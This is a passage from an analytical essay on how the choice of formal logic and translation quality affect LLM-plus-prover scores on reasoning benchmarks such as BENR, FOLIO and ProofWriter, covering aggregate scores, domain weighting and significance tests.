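Beiser and Penz conclude that one should choose, from the formal languages strong enough for the problem, the one that models write best. The logic still matters as a minimum requirement, which some formalisms don't meet. Beiser and colleagues left ASP and Pyke out of their tests on FOLIO, a collection of expert-written problems, because these need classical concepts that ordinary logic programming can hardly express. Every formalism meets the requirement on ProntoQA and ProofWriter, so those results cannot show how much the fit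 between logic and problem would matter on harder material.

### The 2024 comparison of Z3, Prover9 and Pyke

Older models showed the same pattern. *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi, 2024) paired GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Command R+ with three solvers, and found that the share of translations that ran varied by nearly 50% depending on the solver. On the ProofWriter puzzles that allow "unknown" as an answer, 93% of Gemini's translations for Z3 ran, but only 49% of its translations for Pyke did.

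Comparing Z3 with Prover9 gives stronger evidence, because both accept first-order logic and differ mainly in notation. Z3's input looks like Python code, while Prover9's looks like the formulas in a logic textbook. On the same ProofWriter puzzles, GPT-4o scored 96% with Prover9 and 74% with Z3, while Gemini scored 63% with Prover9 and 91% with Z3. The fit between first-order logic and the puzzles is unlikely to explain why the ranking reverses when only the model changes.

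Lam and colleagues also describe how a small translation error can change the result. When they reran an older Z3 system on ProofWriter, its execution rate fell from 99% to 20% because GPT-3.5 kept leaving a bracket out of the command for "all". They fixed the bracket before running their main comparison, which would otherwise have made Z3 look nearly useless for these puzzles.

### How well models write first-order logic

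If translation explains the scores, we need to know how well models translate, but for years the published figures disagreed. GPT-4 translated correctly about 52% of the time on FOLIO but scored around 80% on MALLS, a collection of sentences and formulas that GPT-4 had generated. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) argues that both tests were faulty. FOLIO's test ran a prover on the translated problem and compared the result with the label, so a problem with one bad formula could be marked wrong just like a problem with a dozen. The MALLS score compared truth tables and ignored quantifiers, so a formula with "some" could get full marks where the reference had "every".

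In their own test, they gave models the vocabulary, meaning the predicates and names and what each stands for, and asked only for the formula. A translator normally has to choose the vocabulary too. They used Z3 to check whether each formula was logically equivalent to the reference. OpenAI's o3-mini got 94% right on 159 sentences from logic-course exercises and 80% on 1,565 sentences from FOLIO. Three weaker models got 84% or 85% on the exercises and between 72% and 74% on FOLIO.

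Some of FOLIO's apparent difficulty came from its reference formulas. For "Some musicians love music", the reference was

∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)),

which is true as soon as the world contains one thing that is not a musician. o3-mini wrote "∧" instead of "→", which is correct, and lost the point. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, then checked 275 FOLIO problems and 100 MALLS sentences by hand and found faulty formulas in about 42% of each. After they corrected the formulas and vocabularies, Gemma 4's accuracy on FOLIO rose from 51% to 74%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 48% to 62%. The errors had hidden most of the difference in skill between the two models, which is the difference that matters if translation decides the result.

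These are good scores for the second task, but the first remains largely unmeasured. According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), no existing work directly scores the choice of vocabulary. The paper's example is "Every student passed some exam". One translation uses a predicate Passed(x, y) that relates a student to an exam, and another uses a single predicate, PassedSomeExam(x). Both are correct, but the second leaves no way to specify later which exam the student passed. A third translation mentions grades and so supports inferences that neither of the others does. The level of detail in a translation (its grain) therefore affects what a prover can derive from it, even when the logic stays the same.

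### Syntax errors in the four-logic experiment

Translation can affect the BENR scores most simply by producing formulas that Isabelle rejects. Farjami and colleagues report syntax errors as percentages, and all eight figures correspond to whole numbers of the 103 problems. Converted to counts, they show that DeepSeek made 20 syntax errors in DDL_CJ and GPT-4o made 6. DeepSeek also solved 14 fewer problems than GPT-4o in that logic, which equals the difference in errors.

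The exact match is probably luck, since some of the errors must have occurred on problems that DeepSeek would have failed anyway. DDLE doesn't follow the pattern either, because DeepSeek made four more errors there than GPT-4o and still solved nine more problems. But with GPT-4o, KD leads DDL_CJ by only three problems, and DDL_CJ had four more syntax errors, so notation could easily explain that ranking.

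### Events in one logic, single letters in the other

The level of detail in FOL's translations explains its poor result on ethics better than syntax errors do, since those are too rare. FOL's event style is much more detailed than KD's use of one letter per action. The KD prompt also includes an instruction to reuse a letter when two sentences refer to the same action or concept.

Suppose that Jones promised to help the neighbours, and that anyone who promises to help somebody ought to do so. In the KD style, this becomes p and p → O h, and O h follows in one step. But the model has already done some of the reasoning by applying the general rule to Jones and writing it for him alone. In the event style, the rule covers everyone who makes a promise, and the prover has to match the promise, the person who made it and the people it was made to. If the model writes Promised(e) in one formula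 and MakesPromise(e) in the other, the proof fails. The single letters avoid this mismatch by moving a step from the prover, which checks it, to the model, which might get it wrong without anyone noticing.

Representing actions as events also makes obligations hard to express. The obvious way to write "you must stop the car" is to say that there is an obligatory event of stopping, with you as its agent and the car as what stops. But this formula implies that you do stop the car. Saying that *every* such event is obligatory doesn't help, because that is trivially true if you never stop. Plain FOL can avoid this problem by using a name for the act whether or not anyone performs it, as in Must(s). So if the FOL translations in BENR put obligations into the event style, part of FOL's failure on ethics comes from that style rather than from first-order logic itself.

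The grain of the translation could produce the reversal between commonsense and ethics even without deontic operators. Commonsense inferences often need details that a single letter leaves out, whereas an ethical argument tends to return to the same few facts and actions, which single letters can conveniently represent.

The level of detail in the formulas cannot explain every result. DDLE and DDL_CJ both build their formulas from single letters, yet GPT-4o solved 18 ethical problems in one and 39 in the other. The gap must come from something else, whether that is the logics' rules about duty or how well GPT-4o writes formulas in each.

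### Which prompts stayed the same

Farjami and colleagues anticipate the worry that the systems might have interpreted the English differently. They use the same prompts for every logic to analyse the grammar of a sentence and to generate explanations from commonsense knowledge, and change only the prompts for writing formulas, repairing failed attempts and sketching proofs. They conclude that differences between the logics come from reasoning and proof, not from how the system interpreted the text.

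This reasonable precaution makes it less likely that one system simply misinterpreted the problems, but it doesn't answer the objection about grain. The grammatical analysis may find the same subject, verb and object in both cases, but the KD prompt then requires the model to replace all three with p, so the KD translation keeps less of that information. The repair prompts also differ, and they affect which sentences the model adds when a proof fails.

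The paper states that the parsing prompts were identical throughout, but its overview of the pipeline suggests otherwise. There, the grammatical analysis identifies subjects, verbs and objects for FOL, words such as "must" and "may" for modal logic, and if-then clauses for conditional logic.

### When every hypothesis is supposed to be provable

A problem counts as solved when the prover reaches the hypothesis, so the scores would be easier to trust if some hypotheses were not supposed to follow. BENR does not seem to contain any. Farjami and colleagues describe every folder in terms of how an explanation leads to the hypothesis, and they never mention a problem where the proof should fail. They planned to release the dataset only on publication, so other researchers could not check the individual problems when the paper appeared.

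Without such cases, a translation that makes too much provable looks like a good one. The consistency check removes premises that contradict each other, but a model could pass it by adding the hypothesis itself to the explanation, which would keep the premises consistent and reduce the proof to one step. A less obvious repair adds a sentence of the form "in these circumstances, you ought to do it". With single letters, one such sentence can connect any fact to any duty, whereas in the event style it must also match the details of the existing sentences. The scoring rule and the difference in detail between the two styles therefore both favour KD.

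Premises added during repair may have enlarged KD's lead on ethical problems, but the published averages imply that KD would have been ahead without them. DeepSeek solved 32 ethical problems in KD with an average of 0.72 repair rounds each, or 23 rounds in total. At least nine of the 32 therefore needed no repair, while it solved only seven in FOL, with or without repair. By the same calculation, GPT-4o solved at least 11 problems in KD without repair, compared with a total of six in FOL.

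A simple test would be to give the pipeline the opposite hypothesis as well and see whether it can prove that too.

### What counts as a different logic

All four systems ran inside higher-order logic, so in one sense the experiment used a single logic. KD differs from the FOL system because the researchers wrote a short file of definitions and axioms for it in advance, instead of leaving the model to supply the principles about duty.

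Choosing a logic in this setting means choosing which principles to supply and which notation the model will use for them. That can still be an important choice. KD, DDLE and DDL_CJ disagree about when a conditional duty becomes an actual one, and a wrong principle can lead to wrong proofs. But the comparison between FOL and KD changed the grain and the supplied principles together, and left two combinations untested:

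| | No principles about duty supplied | Principles supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Events and participants | FOL, as tested | Not tested |
| One letter per action | Not tested | KD, as tested |

The most useful missing control is classical logic with the same single letters as KD and explicit axioms about duty. The letters would name actions, and the model would write Must(h) where it now writes O h. The researchers would supply axioms connecting Must, May and Forbidden, and rules for omissions and for combining duties.

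If this version solved about as many ethical problems as KD, then KD's advantage would have come from short formulas and ready-made principles, and a developer could get the same benefit by adding a small library to a classical prover. The lower-left cell of the table would show the effect of the short formulas alone.

If KD still won, it might be because "O h" is easier for models to use correctly than "Must(h)" with its axioms. One test would be to have the model write out the definition, ∀v (r w v → h v), everywhere it now writes O h. The logic would be the same and the prover's task essentially the same, so any fall in the score would be due to translation.

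## The case for a single overall score

A developer usually has to pick one formalism before knowing which problems users will bring, so an overall score seems like the right guide. KD solved the most BENR problems with both models, so on this view the developer should use KD. It matters little whether KD won because of its logic or because models write it well, as long as it also does well, or nearly so, on each part of the test.

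Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single overall score predicts much of what a long list of scores would show. Some strong models also now solve the standard logic tests so reliably without a solver that the choice of logic may hardly affect the result.

### One scale for many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a common scale with the formula

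score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimate capability at 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, which gives predicted WinoGrande scores of about 85% and 93%.

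They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. One number per model accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the formula fits the scores it was fitted to, and fitting those is easier than predicting new ones. But the capability estimates also track how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete, which was not in the data. They are a better guide to this than a typical single benchmark, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

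The research organisation Epoch AI, which publishes a regularly updated index built in this way, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

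### How much one dimension explains

Factor analysis and principal component analysis look for the few combinations of test scores that account for most of the variation between models. Most recent analyses find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% to the first factor and keeps two more. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), two dimensions are enough to approximate the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks.

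Other analyses give the general factor a smaller role. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains only about half the variance. A second, borderline significant component separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models do well on tasks that involve operating software and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis that recovered eight factors from 60 models on 44 benchmarks, so the number of factors depends a good deal on the data and the method.

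The correlation between benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. Almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, so Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) split the models by date. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend, but someone choosing between systems usually compares recent ones.

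We also can't tell from a high correlation what causes it. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. A single underlying ability may improve everything at once, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Someone choosing a general model can ignore the difference, but it matters when we ask whether the pattern also holds for logics.

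### Counting some problems more than others

The usual aggregate score counts every problem equally, including the ones with a wrong label. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a better way to reach a single number. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version in which the chance that model i solves problem j is

p = σ(a_j (θ_i − b_j)).

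This is the same S-curve as before, applied to single problems instead of whole benchmarks. Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the problem's difficulty, and a_j is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When all models answer the same problems, each correct answer adds to the ability estimate in proportion to a_j. Difficulty matters when different models answer different problems.

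Hofmann and colleagues give different models different problems. After each answer, their method picks the remaining problem with the highest value of a²p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem and a is how sharply the problem separates stronger models from weaker ones. This value measures how much the next answer would reveal about the model's ability, and for a given a it is highest when the model has an even chance. A problem the model will solve 95% of the time reveals only about a fifth as much as an equally discriminating one it will solve half the time. Stronger models therefore get harder problems.

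The researchers estimated a and b from 102 models and then followed six others through their training on six benchmarks. They measured validity by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measures the same ability. With ten problems per benchmark, the average error was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for a rival method of choosing problems. The scores also fluctuated less from one training step to the next. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the method had higher validity and steadier scores than random sampling while using a fiftieth of the problems.

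These are gains over raw accuracy. Many of the problems with low discrimination turned out to have wrong labels, so the method reduces the effect of bad labels. That would be useful for logic tests, since Brunello and colleagues found many faulty formulas in FOLIO.

But a problem can also discriminate badly because it belongs to a different domain. Suppose we fit the formula to the four logics in BENR, where KD has the highest overall ability and FOL the lowest. A commonsense problem that FOL solves and KD does not will look like a bad problem, because the weaker system did better on it. The method will give it little weight, and the selection rule will tend to skip it. This is what we want if the problem's label is wrong. But if KD failed because its single letters left out a detail that the inference needed, the method has thrown away evidence that FOL is better at something.

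Hofmann and colleagues avoid much of this danger by fitting a separate scale for each benchmark. They also tried a single scale across all six, which worked less well.

### Strong models without a solver

The second argument for one score is that the solver may no longer matter much. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models ...*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) tested four models on the same problems using two methods. The model either reasoned in prose and answered, or translated the problem into first-order logic, after which a program converted the formulas for a solver. Neither method allowed a second attempt, and if the formulas had invalid syntax, the system guessed.

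The tests were 600 problems from ProofWriter, 500 from ProntoQA and 300 ordering puzzles from LogicalDeduction. Every system scored 100% on ProntoQA. The table shows accuracy on the other two sets, with prose reasoning before the slash and with a solver after it. It also shows the average change across all three.

| Model | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
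| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% / 98.7% | 100% / 99.7% | +0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% / 98.7% | 99.7% / 98.7% | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9% / 98.6% | 100% / 99.3% | +0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% / 98.7% | 100% / 99.6% | −0.13 |

Pan and colleagues gained about 12 points on both ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction by adding a solver to GPT-4. That gain has almost disappeared, partly because models have improved and partly because the earlier system could retry. If the same were true of every kind of reasoning, a developer could leave out the solver, ignore formalisms and compare whole systems by accuracy.

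Every score on these tests is above 96%, which leaves little room to show which method is better, let alone which logic. Three of the four solver systems scored exactly 98.66% on ProofWriter, or about eight errors in 600 problems. These identical scores may mean that the remaining errors come from the labels or the shared conversion program.

ProofWriter and ProntoQA also stop at five steps of inference. Wang and colleagues generated longer problems and found almost no difference between prose reasoning and a solver up to five steps. Beyond that, the solver led by 5 points at six to nine steps, 8 at ten to thirteen and 14 at fourteen to seventeen. Accuracy on the longest problems was 76.7% of its level on the shortest with a solver, and 62.2% with prose reasoning. The solver also led on the fifth of the problems with the most rules, getting 75.7% right compared with 65.1% for prose reasoning.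 The gaps might have been wider if the researchers had not discarded generated problems on which a solver and a model's direct answer disagreed.

The study is also limited to FOL. Its problems contain no obligations and no rules with exceptions, and Wang and colleagues say that the near-tie may not hold for richer logics. The near-tie is good evidence that solvers add little on short FOL problems, but it does not show whether they would help with ethical or default problems.

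### Similar totals, different strengths

One score would still be enough to compare models that reason in prose if they were equally good at every kind of problem. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, tested this with LogiEval, a collection of 6,235 problems from law-school, business-school, civil-service and similar exams. Seven reasoning models scored between 78.7% and 81.4% overall, so they look interchangeable.

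Grok 3 and QwQ-32B had similar totals, 79.6% and 80.3%, but very different scores on some kinds of problem. Grok 3 scored 91.7% on decoding an artificial language and 51.9% on syllogisms, while QwQ-32B scored 54.5% and 73.5%. Even the order of the totals is doubtful, because weighting the ten problem formats by their published sizes gives Grok 3 80.1% and QwQ-32B 79.7%, the reverse of the published order.

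Differences of this size in a total mean little. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) conclude from more than 4,000 models that aggregate leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports that changing only the testing software can move a score by more than five points. The gaps of 37 and 22 points between the two models are much harder to attribute to noise or software.

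Default reasoning produces a similar split. In *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), a conversation starts with general rules about invented things, such as a tool called a "Kitylu", and then reveals one fact at a time. After each fact, the model has to say whether a conclusion still holds. The invented words prevent the model from answering from memory. Some conversations use chains of default rules, while others are about inheritance, where a class passes its properties to its subclasses unless something blocks them.

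GPT-5.1 answered 96.6% of the easy questions and 80.3% of the hard ones correctly when the classes formed a branching tree, but only 64.3% and 55.1% with chains of default rules. Much of the trouble came when it had answered "yes" and the next fact defeated the conclusion. In the default problems, it then gave the correct new answer only 3.5% of the time. Its average of 72.5% over all conditions does not show this weakness. A Gemma 4 model had a slightly higher average, 73.5%, although GPT-5.1 beat it on every inheritance condition.

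This weakness can depend on how a language model is run. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B was 67 points less accurate on facts that defeated its current answer than on facts that supported it. Turning on thinking mode, which makes the model reason at length before answering, reduced the gap to less than one point.

Newer models are uneven on harder logic too. *HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,379 problems that require reasoning about the rules themselves, such as which of two policies overrides the other, whether every policy in a set meets a requirement, or which policy applies to a given employee. Isabelle/HOL verified the answers. Sixteen model configurations averaged 81% on questions about every policy in a set and 79% on relations between policies, but only 45% on combining policies and 44% on selecting the right one.

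GLM-5.3-Flash had the best overall score, 66.0%, but came eleventh of the sixteen models both on relations between policies and on questions about every policy in a set. It ranked first overall because most of the problems involve combining or selecting policies, where it did best.

The four tests that bear on this objection, including the one on legal rules discussed next, all omit the strongest models of late 2026. Wu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to annotate errors but tested models such as GPT-5.4-Mini and Kimi K2.6. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to the best current systems, and the unevenness may have shrunk along with the errors.

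### Ranking models and ranking logics

Nearly all the evidence for a general factor concerns whether one number can rank general models. Whether one number can rank logics used with the same model is a different question, and to answer it we have to keep the model fixed and change how it reaches an answer.

In HOLogicBench, turning on thinking raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy by 3 points on combining policies, but lowered it by 9 on transforming them (applying an exception to a policy, for example) and by 7 on relations between them. Overall accuracy rose by 0.65 points, which alone would suggest that thinking makes no difference.

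*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) comes closer still, because it varies whether the model uses a formalism. It has 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The model either answers directly or translates the rules and the case into Prolog, a logic programming language, for a solver to run. The table gives scores on the hardest cases for three of the eight models, with direct answers, with Prolog, and with Prolog plus worked examples in the prompt. The first two rows show accuracy, and the others show macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives both possible answers equal weight.

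| Task | o3 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax | 33.5 / 44.4 / 15.2 | 15.9 / 44.0 / 33.1 | 41.2 / 21.9 / 21.6 |
| Baggage fee | 37.8 / 18.5 / 90.8 | 28.4 / 40.2 / 52.3 | 6.2 / 5.7 / 85.8 |
| Claim about tax law | 59.5 / 32.3 / 29.5 | 54.0 / 20.2 / 28.7 | 70.0 / 43.9 / 28.7 |
| Immigration appeal | 52.6 / 48.5 / 49.4 | 71.5 / 65.9 / 61.4 | 7.2 / 63.0 / 63.1 |
| Housing law | 20.8 / 39.6 / 43.0 | 18.4 / 41.2 / 46.8 | 32.1 / 45.0 / 42.9 |

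Without worked examples, Prolog scored higher than direct answers on housing law with all eight models, but lower on claims about tax law with seven of them. An average over the five tasks would hide this difference. A single task can also decide which method has the higher average. For o3, Prolog with examples averages 45.6 and direct answers average 40.8, but leaving out the baggage-fee task changes the averages to 34.3 and 41.6.

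The housing result is weaker than it looks, because Prolog did no better than random guessing, which would get a macro-F1 of around 50, and direct answers did much worse. Scores that far below chance suggest that the hard cases are largely ones that models get wrong when they answer directly, and selecting such cases would favour Prolog. Dou and colleagues also kept only tasks for which a model could write a Prolog program that gave the right answer. The 95% intervals are wide, reaching 15 to 19 points either way for most of the tax claims. Adding examples without changing the formalism raised o3's baggage score from 18.5 to 90.8, as the translation view would predict.

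DeonticBench compares one formalism with none, so we can't use it to rank logics either, but BENR compares four. Suppose we apply Ho and colleagues' formula to those four logics, with GPT-4o as the model throughout and C as the capability of each logic. As long as the slopes are positive, a logic with a higher C has a higher predicted score in every domain, so the formula can never predict that two logics will swap places from one domain to another. If the reversals between logics are real, no single number can rank the logics correctly in every domain, even if a single number works well for models.

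We can also correlate scores between domains across the four logics, as Epoch AI does with benchmarks across models. Between the commonsense and ethics folders, the rank correlation is −0.63 with DeepSeek and −0.95 with GPT-4o, so the logics that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. Between the modalities and ethics folders, it is +0.95 and +0.80 respectively. Four logics and ten commonsense problems are too few for these values to be reliable, but they suggest that a single score could cover the modalities and ethics folders, where most problems are about duty, but not commonsense problems as well.

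A plausible reason for the difference is that newer models are usually built with more computing power and better data, and their developers want them to improve at everything. No comparable factor makes a logic better at all kinds of problems at once. Operators for duty and single-letter formulas each help with some problems but not others.

A single overall score still has some practical use. Choosing the best logic for each BENR folder would have added only eight problems to KD's total with GPT-4o and two with DeepSeek. A developer who used KD for everything would therefore lose little if users' problems had the same mix as BENR, which has nearly five ethical problems for every commonsense one. If most of the problems were commonsense, where FOL did better, using KD for everything could be a mistake.

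## When an average hides a reversal, and when the reversal may be chance

A developer can use BENR's published scores to estimate what share of their problems would have to be commonsense ones for FOL to become a better choice than KD. But that estimate assumes FOL's lead on commonsense is real, and a lead on ten problems could be luck.

### The overall gap as a weighted sum

Suppose a test has N problems, of which n_k belong to domain k, and logic A solves a share a_k of the problems in that domain. Its overall score is

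A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … , where w_k = n_k / N.

Each weight w_k is the domain's share of the test. If logic B solves shares b_k of the same problems, subtracting its score gives

A − B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

The overall gap is therefore the sum of the domain gaps, each multiplied by its domain's share of the test. Large domains dominate it. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) makes the same point about language models that stand in for survey respondents. The next table applies the formula to KD's lead over FOL, in percentage points. A minus sign means FOL is ahead.

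| Domain | Share of BENR | Gap, DeepSeek | Contribution | Gap, GPT-4o | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | 4.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commonsense | 9.7% | −20.0 | −1.9 | −30.0 | −2.9 |
| Default reasoning | 16.5% | +29.4 | +4.9 | +5.9 | +1.0 |
| Modalities | 23.3% | +29.2 | +6.8 | +45.8 | +10.7 |
| (Bio)ethics | 45.6% | +53.2 | +24.3 | +63.8 | +29.1 |
| Overall | 100% | | +34.0 | | +37.9 |

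FOL's lead of 20 or 30 points on commonsense reduces KD's overall lead by only two or three points. Farjami and colleagues warn that the aggregate results obscure this pattern.

### What happens when the mix changes

A domain-weighted average uses the same formula but sets every weight to one fifth. It changes the scores as follows:

| Model and weighting | FOL | KD | DDLE | DDL_CJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
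| DeepSeek, by item | 42.7% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek, by domain | 63.2% | 81.6% | 68.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, by item | 39.8% | 77.7% | 51.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o, by domain | 57.8% | 74.9% | 60.3% | 68.7% |

KD comes first in every row, although its lead over FOL falls by about half when every domain counts equally instead of every problem. With DeepSeek, the same change moves DDL_CJ from second place to last, and its 18-point lead over FOL becomes a 3-point deficit.

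That 3-point loss depends on a single problem. When the five domains count equally, one problem in the classical logic folder is worth four points, as much as nine ethical problems. FOL solved all five classical problems and DDL_CJ solved four. If DDL_CJ had solved the fifth, it would have beaten FOL by 64.3% to 63.2%. Weighting the domains equally keeps the ethics folder from dominating the average, but it also makes the average more sensitive to chance results in the smallest folders.

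Neither average reflects the problems that a particular developer's users will bring. To see how much the mix matters, take a test with only commonsense and ethical problems, and let x be the share of commonsense. With DeepSeek, the expected scores are

KD: 0.700x + 0.681(1 − x)

FOL: 0.900x + 0.149(1 − x).

FOL is ahead when its advantage on commonsense outweighs KD's advantage on ethics:

0.200x > 0.532(1 − x), or x > 0.532 / (0.532 + 0.200) ≈ 0.73.

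On a test with only commonsense and ethics problems, FOL overtakes KD once commonsense makes up more than about 73% of the problems. With GPT-4o, FOL's advantage on commonsense is 0.300 and KD's on ethics is 0.638, so the threshold is about 68%. If the rest of the test keeps BENR's mix of the other four folders, the thresholds fall to 67% and 60%, because KD's lead across those folders is smaller than its lead on ethics alone.

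These thresholds are rough. FOL led on commonsense with DeepSeek by two problems. A lead of one would have raised the 73% threshold to 84%, and a lead of three would have lowered it to 64%. Even at 64%, most of the questions a developer's users ask would be commonsense ones.

The formula also shows which rankings don't depend on the mix. With DeepSeek, KD solved at least as many problems as DDLE and DDL_CJ in all five folders, so no mix can put either ahead. With GPT-4o, KD's first place does depend on the mix, because DDL_CJ did better on default reasoning and ethics. KD's overall lead of three problems comes from the modalities folder. If that folder had contained 13 problems instead of 24, with the same success rates, DDL_CJ would have come first.

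### Why this is not Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox is a more surprising kind of reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. This was possible because the age mix of cases differed between the two countries.

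The equivalent here would be a logic with a higher success rate than another in every domain but a lower one overall. That can't happen in BENR because every logic is tested on the same 103 problems, so each domain has the same weight for every logic. A logic that does at least as well as another in every domain must therefore do at least as well overall. A reversal in BENR only requires one logic to lead another in some domains and trail it in others, which is not paradoxical.

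The paradox becomes possible when two systems' scores have different denominators. One common way to produce this is to count only the translations that the solver can run. Here is an invented test with 50 commonsense and 50 ethical problems:

| Formalism | Commonsense: right, of those that ran | Ethical: right, of those that ran | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 of 40 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
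| B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |

B is more accurate in both domains, but A is more accurate overall because most of A's working translations are of commonsense problems, which are easier, while most of B's are of ethical ones. This reversal could not happen if B's lower rate, on ethics, were above A's higher rate, on commonsense, because an overall rate always lies between the highest and lowest rates that go into it.

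The results change again when failed translations count as wrong answers. A then solves 64% of the commonsense problems and B solves 36%, while B leads on ethics by 40% to 8% and overall by 38 problems to 36. B's 90% accuracy on commonsense was measured only on the 20 problems that it translated into something that ran.

Real results can shift by a similar amount. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, 131 of 5,020 first-order translations failed to run or gave no usable outcome, as did 134 of 346 translations into MiniZinc, a language for constraint problems. Leaving out these failures would raise accuracy from 78% to 80% for the first-order translations and from 36% to 59% for the MiniZinc ones.

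Beiser and colleagues avoid this by also reporting accuracy over all problems. They also exclude FOLIO from the four-way comparison, since they tested only the two FOL notations on it. Including it would have given those two a different and probably harder mix of problems. In their results, textbook FOL came out ahead of NLTK's notation because more of its translations ran. Measuring accuracy only on translations that ran would miss this advantage, since the two notations were about equally accurate on those.

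BENR's solving times, which leave out the failures, have the same weakness. FOL was slowest on the ethics folder, where the seven problems it solved with DeepSeek took an average of 130 seconds. If we weight each folder's time by the number of problems FOL solved in it, the failures in ethics reduce that folder's weight, and the overall average is 95 seconds. Weighting by folder size gives 109 seconds, which matches the published figure. For KD, which solved most problems in every folder, the two methods give 64 and 66 seconds. KD is therefore faster by 31 or 43 seconds, depending on the method.

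Neither method makes the comparison entirely fair, which would require looking only at the problems that both logics solved.

### Could ten commonsense problems mislead?

On the commonsense problems, FOL beat KD by 9 to 7 with DeepSeek and by 8 to 5 with GPT-4o. Small leads like these are common even between equally good logics. If two logics each had an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of each other, a logic chosen in advance would lead by at least two problems in about a fifth of ten-problem tests.

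McNemar's test is the usual way to check such a lead when two systems attempt the same problems. It uses only the problems that one system solved and the other failed, since the rest don't favour either system. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* explains it with an example of 20 problems. Both methods solve seven, neither solves four, the new method alone solves eight, and the old method alone solves one. If the methods were equally good, each of the nine problems that only one method solved would be like a fair coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, would be 0.039. This is the p-value, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

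In general, if one system alone solves b problems and the other alone solves c, then, in the formula given in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026),

p = min{1, 2 · Pr[Binom(b + c, ½) ≤ min(b, c)]},

where Binom(b + c, ½) is the number of heads in b + c fair tosses.

Farjami and colleagues publish totals for each folder but not which problems each logic solved, so we can't calculate exact values for BENR. We can find the range of possible ones. With DeepSeek, FOL failed one commonsense problem and KD failed three. If KD also failed the problem that FOL failed, the split is 2 to 0 and p = 2 × (½)² = 0.5. Otherwise the split is 3 to 1 and p is 0.63. With GPT-4o, the most favourable split for FOL is 3 to 0, for which p = 2 × (½)³ = 0.25. The same reasoning gives these ranges for the other folders where the two logics differ:

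| Domain | Lead, DeepSeek | p-value | Lead, GPT-4o | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (10) | FOL by 2 | 0.50–0.63 | FOL by 3 | 0.25–0.45 |
| Default reasoning (17) | KD by 5 | 0.06–0.23 | KD by 1 | 1 |
| Modalities (24) | KD by 7 | 0.016–0.092 | KD by 11 | 0.001–0.007 |
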